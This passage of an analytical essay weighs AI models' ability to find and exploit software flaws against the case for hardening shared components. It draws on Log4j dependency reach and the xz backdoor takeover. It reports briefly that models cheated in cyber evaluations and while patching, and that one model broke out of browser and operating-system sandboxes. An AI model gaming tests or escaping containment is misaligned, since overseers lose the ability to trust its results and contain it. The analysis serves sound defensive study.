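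However, AISLE gave the models the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, explained what the function did, and told them which value came from the network. Mythos Preview had to find the flawed code itself. AISLE's test also didn't check whether the models could recognise safe code, so a program that called all code vulnerable would have scored eight out of eight. Fort later ran six of the models on both the flawed function and the patched one, three times each. All six reported the flaw every time, but only one consistently recognised that the patched version was safe, and three reported a flaw in it every time.

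AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, is better evidence because small models scanned a whole codebase without anyone choosing the function for them, and they repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw. The scanner also found new FreeBSD flaws, which the maintainers confirmed. These are stronger evidence than the first flaw, which AISLE already knew about when it built the scanner. Keeping Mythos-class models scarce would therefore not stop attackers from finding flaws.

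The best models seem to make reports at this step more trustworthy. Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried the model, says it spent far less time determining whether findings were real, because many came with a working demonstration. For a maintainer with a few spare hours a week, trustworthy reports may matter more than the number of flaws found.

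### Turning a flaw into an exploit

The evidence for a jump is much clearer here. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On the old trend, a model with Mythos Preview's skill would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. Some sceptics saw little difference between the two models, partly because they used scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

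*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that proving a flaw exists is easier than exploiting it. A proof of concept triggers the flaw, often by making the program crash. A working exploit gives the attacker something useful, such as the ability to run their own code on the machine. Cheng and colleagues compare how well Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6 build working exploits. Carlini and colleagues make the same comparison, as does *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026).

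| Test | What the models had to work with | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 (Carlini and colleagues) | Flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, over several hundred attempts | 181 exploits | 2 |
| ExploitBench (Cheng and colleagues) | 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with their patches | 21 flaws exploited | 0 |
| ExploitGym (Cheng and colleagues) | 898 known flaws in widely used software, with a two-hour limit | 157 flaws exploited | 15 |
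| Firefox patches (Xiao and colleagues) | 18 published patches | 8 flaws exploited | 1 |

Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it didn't design all the tests. University researchers led the work on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and the ExploitBench team verified the company's results on that benchmark. The ExploitGym score also understates how well Mythos Preview did. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow the required kind of attack, so the model exploited about a quarter of the flaws that do.

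The tests are easier than real attacks in some ways. ExploitGym's standard setting turns off security defences, and both Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. A full browser runs a web page's code in a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage if an attacker takes control of that code. But Carlini and colleagues report one case in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to break out of both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The model can therefore sometimes defeat the full set of defences, but we can't tell from one case how often.

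The work by Xiao and colleagues matters most to ordinary organisations, because it starts from patches that anyone can read. They gave models 18 security fixes from Firefox's public code. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in roughly twelve hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release a fix to users after it appeared in the public code. From 21 Windows patches, for which it had no source code, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that turned an ordinary user account into full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Human attackers used to be much slower. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

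These exploits are only part of an attack. The Windows ones require an existing account on the machine, and an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But building the exploit was the step that depended most on scarce experts. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, so this is better evidence about competent programmers than about everyone else.

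### Carrying an attack through several stages

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

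AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference on The Last Ones, so it is weak evidence that either model is better. The results do show that two companies had models capable of a long attack within weeks of each other.

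AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending it, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but says it doesn't know how the model would do against a well-defended one.

Tests of this kind are also becoming too easy. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They succeeded at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, of which there were only six, so AISI could no longer use those tasks to find the models' limits. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, which is another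 reason to be cautious about small differences in scores.

Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, describes a harder test in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It gave the model, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On a separate set of multi-stage attacks, its average success rate was 59 percent, compared with Sol's 27 percent. It also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system.

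The failures are at least as important for the argument about hardening. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, and GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Its score for evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Its exploit for a common browser worked with the sandbox turned off, but with normal settings an attacker would have needed another vulnerability to escape the sandbox. Good defences still stopped a model that had improved greatly at most other things. Defenders can't predict from a single generation of models how long that will last.

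Anthropic's newer models seem to continue the trend, though with fewer published numbers. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1, from September, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. In November, Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reported that the company had seen Mythos 5.2 improve further at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model and that Fable, the public version, has safeguards against misuse. A high score for Mythos 5.2 therefore doesn't mean every Fable user can get the same help.

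Models without such safeguards are catching up. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer figure also holds for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would reach its April level between August and November 2026.

### Writing patches

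Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting vulnerabilities also made it better at patching them. Public results on patching are much less impressive. Compagna (2026), writing for the security firm Endor Labs, asked Claude Fable 5 to fix 200 real vulnerabilities. It passed the functional tests on 59.8 percent of them but the security tests on only 19.0 percent. It also ran out of time and cheated more often than any earlier model. This is one test by a company that sells security products, and the model may do better with more time. Still, the results suggest that a patch that looks finished is often not safe to install.

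Exploits are generally easier to automate than patches, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, for example by testing whether it reads a secret file. A patch must close every way of reaching the flaw without breaking anything that users rely on, and a maintainer has to be willing to look after the new code for years. An exploit that works one time in five can be very useful to an attacker who is free to try again, but a maintainer has to get a patch right before publishing it. Some patches are easy, though, and one of the small models that AISLE tested proposed essentially the same repair for the OpenBSD flaw as the real one.

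People also remain important in defensive work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the value of these models may depend less on full autonomy than on how well people direct them and check their output.

### Attacks, and the rise in reported flaws

Laboratory results don't measure how much harm attackers have done with AI. *5 Takes on Mythos*, by foxphilip, says that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI's part in cyberattacks largely as a hypothetical, while the 2026 edition records real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. In a semi-autonomous attack, the AI does some of the work without supervision and people do the rest. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing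 the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of threats (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

The surge in hacking that some people expected in April did not come immediately. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security specialists had reacted calmly. That month is weak evidence of what the model could do for criminals, because Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. Sceptics had better evidence from GPT-5.5, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and also launched without catastrophe. The calm in May was still a poor predictor of the autumn, because by October attackers were exploiting PHP flaws that researchers had turned into a working attack with AI's help.

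The number of reported flaws rose much sooner. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded in a standard public register. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Wilkes notes in *Full Fathom Five* that Microsoft fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities in its regular monthly release in June, a record for a single release.

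Such figures mainly measure how hard people are looking for flaws, rather than how much danger there is. When a hospital starts screening everyone for a disease, it diagnoses more cases even if no more people are ill. Software companies searched much harder in the spring of 2026, with better tools and more money. The flaws they fixed already existed, and once users install a patch, attackers have one fewer way in. A month with few reported flaws could mean that software had become safer, or just that fewer people had searched.

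More fixes can still lead to more harm for a time, because every published patch also helps attackers. An organisation that could keep up with fifty patches a month may fall behind with two hundred. Checking whether this is happening would require counting break-ins and lost services, and measuring how long systems stay unpatched after attackers have a working exploit.

The age of the flaws supports part of the infrastructure claim. People introduced the OpenBSD vulnerability 27 years before a model found it in 2026. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability when someone reorganised the code in 2010. People and automated tests then missed it for 16 years, although FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Stricter limits on AI would have left both flaws in place for another person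 or model to find.

The capability claim is right that many of these flaws did little damage while finding and using them took rare skill. Models have made this work easier, most clearly for building exploits, and an attacker has to do it only once. An exploit that costs $2,000 to build is a poor investment against one small company but a very good one against software that thousands of companies run.

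## How one shared component exposes many systems: Log4j

PHP is one of many pieces of software that companies run without having chosen them. Programmers rarely write everything a program needs. They download packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as Maven Central for the programming language Java and npm for JavaScript. Those packages need other packages in turn. A dependency graph maps these needs, with a point for each package and an arrow from it to every package it needs directly.

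In *Small World with High Risks*, a study of npm, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) define a package's reach as all the packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. They also count the packages that it depends on, directly or indirectly. Anyone who installs the package implicitly trusts all of these.

### A registry of ten packages

Suppose a registry holds only ten packages, of which four are finished programs and six are building blocks. One of the building blocks is a logger, which records what a program does so that its operators can trace problems.

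| Package | What it needs directly | Steps to the logger |
|---|---|---|
| Shop website | Web framework | 3 |
| Clinic booking system | Web framework, email sender | 3 |
| Payroll program | Report writer | 3 |
| Weather app | Chart drawer | Never gets there |
| Web framework | Database connector | 2 |
| Report writer | Database connector | 2 |
| Email sender | Database connector | 2 |
| Chart drawer | Nothing | Never gets there |
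| Database connector | Logger | 1 |
| Logger | Nothing | – |

Only the database connector depends on the logger directly, but seven of the other nine packages depend on it indirectly. The shop's programmers chose only the web framework, so their own list of dependencies contains nothing else. To find out that they run the logger, they would have to look up what the framework needs, and then what the connector needs. The shop's owner, who bought a finished website, may not have the list.

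Averages hide how many packages depend on the logger. The average package in this example depends on 1.8 others and has 1.8 others depending on it. The two averages are always equal because each dependency counts once in both. But no package depends on more than four others, while seven depend on the logger. Someone who checked how many packages each program depends on would find nothing alarming.

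A repair has to pass back through the same chain of dependencies. If every package requires an exact version of the next one, the logger's maintainers must first publish a patch, then the connector's maintainers must publish a version that uses the patched logger, and then the framework's maintainers must publish a version that uses the new connector. The shop can then get the repair by updating its framework. It could also require the patched logger directly, but only if someone there knew about it.

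### The flaw and the race to repair it

Log4j is a logging library for Java, maintained by volunteers under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. The fullest account of what went wrong is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), which draws on interviews and written answers from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. In July 2013 a user requested a feature that would let Log4j look up information held elsewhere. The user also supplied the code, which the maintainers reviewed and accepted. The feature did what the user wanted, but programs routinely log text that strangers send them, and Log4j didn't properly check lookups in that text. A stranger could therefore make a server fetch and run the stranger's code.

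Between 2015 and 2019, several researchers publicly described how attackers could abuse the Java lookup system that the feature relied on. The flaw in Log4j itself went unreported until 24 November 2021, when a security engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba privately told Apache about it.

Apache thought the secrecy of coordinated disclosure was impractical for software with so many users, and its developers discussed the fix publicly from 29 November. On 6 December they tagged a trial version of the repaired software. Three days later BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The post analysed the trial version, so the Board thought it reasonable to suspect that someone had worked out the flaw from the repair, though it couldn't confirm this. Apache brought its release forward and published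 the patch on 10 December.

Attackers and researchers began scanning for vulnerable servers almost immediately. One company saw a spike within two hours of publication, and five days after the disclosure Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, called exploitation "unbelievably simple". The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity in the US government's vulnerability database. The Board found no sign of malicious use before 9 December. The only earlier activity, at the start of the month, looked like somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration.

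After the first patch, researchers looking closely at Log4j found more flaws, and Apache published further fixes for the current version on 14, 18 and 28 December. A team that had installed the first patch over the weekend of 11 December had to update the same machines three more times to stay up to date. Defenders also struggled to tell attackers from researchers, because both were probing their servers.

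### What it cost, and what didn't happen

The Board's most concrete measure of the effort is that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year's work for sixteen people. Much of the work in such organisations was finding Log4j, because Apache had no list of its users and many suppliers had built the library into products without telling their customers. Organisations that couldn't patch at once tried to filter out attack traffic, deleted the vulnerable part of the library or disconnected machines. The emergency also delayed other work, including repairs to other vulnerabilities.

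In July 2022, the Board reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It also found, to its surprise, that attackers had generally used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It warned that the evidence was thin, because many organisations kept no record of Log4j attacks and most victims had no duty to report a break-in. Still, one security company investigated several cases between January and March 2022 in which criminals got in through Log4j and used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Other companies saw state-backed attackers using the flaw.

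Defenders' work over that December probably explains part of the good outcome, and unreported break-ins may explain another part. Getting in also may not have been the hardest step. An attacker who controls one server still has to do more skilled work to reach, for example, the controls of a power station. If a shortage of skilled attackers limited the damage in 2021, a flaw with the same reach could do more harm today, because models can now complete long attacks on simulated company networks. This is the best argument that advocates of restricting models can draw from Log4j. We can't judge from the Board's evidence how much weight to give it, because nobody counted the attackers who got in and then stopped.

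### Copies that remain in use

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in systems for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". So far, the forecast looks sound. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* reported that almost half of new downloads in early 2022 were of flawed versions. *Unnecessary Risk*, an analysis by Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, found that the share had fallen to about 13 percent in 2025, or roughly 40 million downloads, even though a patch had existed for almost four years. The share was 9 percent in the United States, 28 percent in China and 29 percent in India.

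Downloads are a poor measure of how many vulnerable systems are running, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times and a single download may end up in a product with a million users. The security company Contrast Security has a better measure because it observes applications as they run. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports that 12 percent of Java applications in Contrast's data still used a vulnerable version in late 2024. This is close to Sonatype's 13 percent, but partly by luck, since the two companies counted different things. Contrast's customers also may not be typical, but neither figure suggests that the problem is nearly over.

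Sonatype blames habit and unclear responsibility more than ignorance of the patch. Programmers choose a package's version when they first build a program and have no reason to revisit that choice while the program works. When the flawed package came in through another package, there may be no team that feels responsible for replacing it.

### How far a component can reach

Google (2021) surveyed all of Maven Central in the week after the disclosure. Its corrected count was just over 17,000 packages, about 4 percent of the registry, with at least one version that depended on the part of Log4j that contained the flaw. By comparison, the median serious flaw in Maven Central affected less than 0.1 percent of packages. People still quote Google's first count of 35,863 packages, more than 8 percent, which is too high because it included a second part of Log4j that the official notice named before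 it was corrected.

Google reported dependency depth only for its first, larger count of affected packages. About 7,000 of those packages depended on Log4j directly, so roughly four in five had acquired it through another dependency. Most of the affected packages had it five levels down, and some had it nine. This depth slowed repairs because Java projects commonly ask for an exact version of each dependency. In npm, projects often accept any compatible newer version, so both patches and new mistakes spread faster. Within a week, maintainers had fixed about 13 percent of the affected Java packages. Google found that fewer than half of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws in the Java registry had ever been fixed.

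The Board cites a ranking that put Log4j 252nd by downloads in the months before the disclosure. A programme that paid experts to audit the 100 most downloaded Java packages would therefore have missed it.

Some components reach much further. Zimmermann and colleagues mapped the dependencies among 676,539 npm packages as of April 2018. The average package depended directly on 2.8 others and on about 80 in total. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20 to 25 percent of the registry. In March 2016, somebody removed a tiny package called left-pad from npm, and a large share of all packages became unavailable because they depended on it directly or indirectly.

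The same concentration makes defence more practical. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that if reviewers checked the 1,500 packages on which most others depend, the average package would rely on only a tenth as many unchecked ones. But the reviewers would also have to check updates, and reviewing one new release of each of the top 400 packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines of code. Influence is similarly concentrated among maintainers, twenty of whom could together affect more than half of npm.

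More recent measurements suggest that the average hasn't improved, at least for popular software. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects in each of ten registries. The Java projects needed 5.4 packages directly and 74.9 indirectly, while the JavaScript projects needed 30.9 directly and 52.8 indirectly. The totals are almost the same, at 80.3 and 83.7. Arafat concludes that indirect dependencies are a much bigger problem in Java, where each direct dependency brings in more of them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the JavaScript figures include tools that only developers use and the Java figures don't.

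Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman (2025), in *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*, analysed a graph of 1.4 million packages and releases and found that a few hubs support most projects. They built the graph starting from the 5,000 packages with the most dependents, so it was bound to contain hubs. Google's and Zimmermann's counts are better evidence of concentration because they cover whole registries. Many of the hubs in the 2025 study are testing tools, which programmers use while writing software and usually leave out of the finished product. A flaw in one of these would threaten programmers' machines more than their customers' servers.

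A flaw's reach also has little to do with how serious it is on any one machine. In November 2026, researchers using AI found a Java vulnerability and named it Java4Shell. Arntz (2026) describes it in *Java4Shell* as critical but narrow in reach. How dangerous a flaw is to society depends on both what an attacker can do with it and how many systems contain it, but severity scores mostly measure the first.

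### Whether software can collapse like linked networks

People who worry about fragile infrastructure sometimes cite *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), a physics paper showing that two networks that depend on each other can collapse abruptly where a single network would decline gradually. In its example, a power grid supplies electricity to the communications network that controls its power stations.

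In the model, each node in either network depends on one node in the other. Some nodes in the first network fail at random. Their partners fail as well, and so does any node that has lost its connection to its network's main cluster. Each round of failures cuts off more nodes, whose partners fail in the next round, until the failures stop or no nodes are left.

For networks with random links, the end point follows from a short equation. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

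S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

The part in brackets is the chance that a node still has a connection to the main cluster. When two networks depend on each other, a node has to keep its connection in both, so the bracket counts twice:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

With four links per node, the squared equation gives an abrupt collapse. If 38 percent of nodes fail at the start, about 37 percent of the system still works at the end, but if 39 percent fail, almost none of it does. A single network with the same losses would still be 54 percent intact, and would break up only after losing three-quarters of its nodes. Hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they make linked networks more fragile, because a hub can fail when its poorly connected partner does.

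Dependency graphs only partly meet these assumptions. The most important difference is that dependence between packages mostly runs one way. The shop needs the logger but not vice versa, so a failure can't pass back and forth between them and grow. Losing its connection to the main cluster also doesn't stop a package from working; one that needs no other package can run alone. Finally, a package can be vulnerable without failing. The 17,000 Java packages kept working normally in December 2021, which was one reason their users could overlook them.

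The Log4j flaw therefore exposed many systems at the same time rather than in a cascade, and we can count them by following the arrows in the graph. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues applies better to running services, where dependence can go both ways. For example, a cloud company's engineers may need a login service to repair a failed cloud, while the login service runs on that same cloud. Even there, the model leaves out batteries, spare capacity and people who reroute work by hand. It supports separating services so that they don't need each other to recover, but we can't use it to tell how close any real system is to sudden collapse.

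### Component failure or normal accident

By Perrow's definitions, Log4j was closer to a component failure accident than to a normal accident. One flaw in one part was enough to let attackers in, and it worked the same way wherever they could reach it. A break-in at one company also didn't cause the next. Attackers had to attack each server separately, although automation made that easy.

A defender of Perrow could correctly point out that the Log4j flaw came from combining two normal functions, logging strangers' text and looking up information. The danger in the Mars Polar Lander also came from a combination of normal parts, when its software responded to an expected signal from its legs. But the Log4j flaw was a single interaction that an expert could have understood in advance. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who knew the risks of the lookup system could have found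 the problem in 2013. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators had to untangle several faults while misleading instruments hid one of them.

This ordinary design mistake became a worldwide emergency because thousands of otherwise unconnected systems contained copies of Log4j. Neither complexity nor coupling measures how widely a component is copied.

Log4j is mixed evidence for high-reliability theory. Apache had clear procedures for reviewing, testing and approving code, but the flaw got through them and lasted eight years. The theory's supporters can reply that the project lacked the right people, since it depended on volunteers who had no money for a specialist security review. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing wouldn't have caught the flaw, though an extensive audit might have. The failure therefore came more from missing expertise than from complexity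 that a well-equipped organisation couldn't manage.

High-reliability theory better explains the response. According to the Board, the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had trained staff and practised procedures. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld would have predicted this from sensitivity to operations and commitment to resilience. Few organisations were this well prepared. The Board relied on interviews and didn't compare losses between prepared and unprepared organisations, so we can't say how much preparation helped.

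The Board also noted that finding the flaw earlier in a published version would have required much the same response. Audits before release can prevent some emergencies, but once a flawed component has spread, the systems that use it need repair however soon the flaw is found. How severe the emergency is then depends mainly on whether users can find the component and replace it.

AI played no part in the events the Board describes. A person wrote the feature, another person found the flaw eight years later, and the flaw was so easy to exploit that attackers didn't need a model's help. Restricting AI models would have made no difference in December 2021. The case for hardening shared components was already strong before models could find or exploit flaws like this one.

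## How trust in a few maintainers can be abused: xz

A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a maintainer of xz and then added a backdoor, a hidden means of access that its author intends to use later. Log4j's flaw, by contrast, began with a user who apparently just wanted a useful feature. xz is a set of tools and a code library for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and it became widely used on Linux. By 2021 he was maintaining the project alone and without pay.

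### From first contribution to release rights

On 29 October 2021 Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. More followed, and Collin began accepting them early in 2022. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next, largely from the project's public emails. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was taking too long over Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the changes. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

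The complaints became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems, among other things, limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathized and suggested that Collin hand part of the project to someone else. By the end of the month, Collin had called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

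The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of these email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Someone probably created them to pressure Collin into sharing control. But Collin might have accepted the help anyway, since he badly needed it and Jia Tan was doing useful work.

By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could add changes to xz directly. Collin published a release in January 2023, and Jia Tan published the next one in March. Two days later, Jia Tan arranged to receive a Google testing service's bug reports about xz. The first backdoored release, version 5.6.0, came out on 24 February 2024, and a second, 5.6.1, on 9 March. Collin says that Jia Tan created and signed both.

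It is hard to name a rule that would have protected Collin. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 changes by Jia Tan across several projects. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such a pattern is difficult to distinguish from an enthusiastic, honest contributor's. Participants at an industry meeting, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), said that a harmful change can look like an honest mistake and warned against relying on a single maintainer or reviewer. By 2023 xz had two maintainers, which would have made it look safer to anyone counting them, but one of the two was the attacker.

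### How a compression library came to matter to remote login

Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux-based operating systems modified it to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modification brought in a systemd library, which in turn needed the xz library. As a result, xz's code ran inside the program that decides who may log in.

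OpenSSH's developers could have checked every line of their own program without finding the link, because the distributions had added it. Arch Linux and Gentoo didn't make the modification, so their users weren't exposed by this route. The link fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well, since one component served several unrelated purposes and could affect a part of the system that its users didn't associate with it. But nobody planned the combination of faults at Three Mile Island, whereas the xz attacker found a useful interaction and deliberately exploited it.

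The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in. Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, gives stealing encryption keys and installing malware as possible uses, though nobody knows what the attacker planned. Red Hat, which makes a widely used commercial Linux distribution, found that the backdoor worked only on standard Linux servers with one common type of processor. Phones, home routers and other small devices were not targets.

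A developer nearly blocked the attack without knowing about it. On 29 February 2024, the developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading xz's, as part of a general effort to reduce systemd's dependencies. The project accepted the change five days later, and it would apparently have defeated the backdoor once distributions adopted it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker learned of the plan and hurried. Even if he is wrong, the episode supports Leveson and colleagues' advice to cut unnecessary complexity, because removing a dependency can stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

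### The discovery and the slack that made it matter

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, was running precise speed tests on a computer with a development version of Debian and wanted the machine to be as idle as possible. He saw that failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time, then remembered an odd warning from tests of the database Postgres a few weeks earlier. In a comment posted as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he denied the common account that he had noticed a slow login, and said the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". In his public report, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured an increase from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds for a failed login and wrote that he was not a security researcher.

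According to Red Hat, Freund privately reported his findings to Debian on 27 March. He published them on 29 March. By then the backdoored releases had been available for almost five weeks, but few ordinary servers had them installed.

| System | Status by 29 March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Debian's development versions | Received 5.6.0 from 26 February, and later 5.6.1 |
| Fedora Rawhide, its development version | Users had probably received a backdoored release |
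| Fedora 40, before its final release | Some users may have received one |
| Ubuntu 24.04, before its final release | Development packages affected; beta postponed a week |
| Debian stable, Fedora 38 and 39, Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Not affected |

Distributions try new software on volunteers and testers before adding it to the stable versions that most companies run. The attacker evidently saw this wait as an obstacle. Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer about the new release three days after publishing it, and asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1 the day before Freund's announcement. An account named Hans Jansen, which had helped with xz in 2023 and had no other visible presence online, made the same request to Debian.

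Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* says that if Freund had found the backdoor two or three months later, it would also have reached Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Amazon Linux and others. The article is referring to Fedora 40's role as the starting point for Red Hat's next major version, so the backdoor would probably have taken longer to reach most of those companies' production servers. Ubuntu 24.04 was at more immediate risk because its final release was due that April.

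This slack limited the damage only because somebody found the backdoor before the slack ran out. A waiting period in which nobody looks closely at the new software only postpones the attack. Waiting also increases the risk in cases like Log4j, where each day before an organisation installs a patch gives attackers another day to get in.

### What xz adds to the two theories

Freund's persistence resembles the preoccupation with failure found in high-reliability organisations, but no organisation had assigned him to check xz. If he had ignored the processor time, no procedure would have required anyone else to investigate. High-reliability theory is about organisations that make such attention routine, so one engineer's curiosity is weak evidence for it.

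The response to the backdoor is better evidence. Red Hat activated plans it had prepared for such emergencies and brought in the US government's cybersecurity agency, which gave those affected a shared place to work. Forty-eight organisations took part before the announcement. Debian returned to the older version of xz the day before the announcement, then rebuilt the machines it uses to prepare software. According to *XZ Utils backdoor*, Ubuntu's developers rebuilt every package in the coming version because they couldn't be sure in time that the backdoor hadn't affected other packages.

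Perrow would have expected people to notice earlier signs and misread them, and they did. In 2021 the Jia Tan account replaced some code in another project with a less secure version, and nobody objected. On 4 March 2024, Red Hat's testing tools began reporting errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan responded with an explanation and an apparent fix, which people accepted. The staff at Three Mile Island misunderstood their plant because of a misleading light. In the xz case, the people who saw the errors took them to the maintainer, as a careful organisation would want, and the maintainer lied to them.

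An exhausted maintainer fits both theories, but the handover supports critics such as Kroll and colleagues because the hazard was public. Collin had described his limits on a public mailing list almost two years before the attack. Jia Tan began the attack by offering help, and many companies that used xz could have offered help or money too.

### Whether a lucky discovery means others were missed

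The Star's *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024) reported that the attacker could easily have succeeded without Freund's curiosity. If finding the xz backdoor took so many coincidences, similar ones may still be hidden.

If q is the chance that someone discovers a backdoor like the one in xz, we should expect (1 − q)/q undiscovered backdoors for each one found. That is nine if q is one in ten, and one if q is one in two. We can learn very little about q from a single discovery. Even if q were one in ten, nine would be an average over many attacks, not a count of backdoors that exist today.

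The story of a lucky escape may also make q look too low. Freund found the backdoor by an improbable route, but there were other ways to find it. It was already causing errors in other people's tests, and more people were using the new release. If the chance of discovery had been 5 percent each month, it would have been about 71 percent over two years. A backdoor missed in March could therefore still have been found later, though the attacker might have used it on some servers in the meantime.

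Leveson and colleagues ask how many other safeguards still worked in nuclear near misses, and the question is useful here too. The systemd change might have disabled the backdoor in later versions, and stable distributions hadn't yet taken the new release. There was therefore more protection than one man's curiosity, though it was shrinking by the week.

There is some direct evidence of other attempts. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described a similar approach to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects. Fortune (2024) reported that someone had asked the foundation for a maintainer's role in a popular project to fix supposed critical vulnerabilities, and that the foundation saw a similar pattern in two more projects. The foundation recognised the danger and refused. These cases show that takeover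 attempts happen, but not that any remain hidden.

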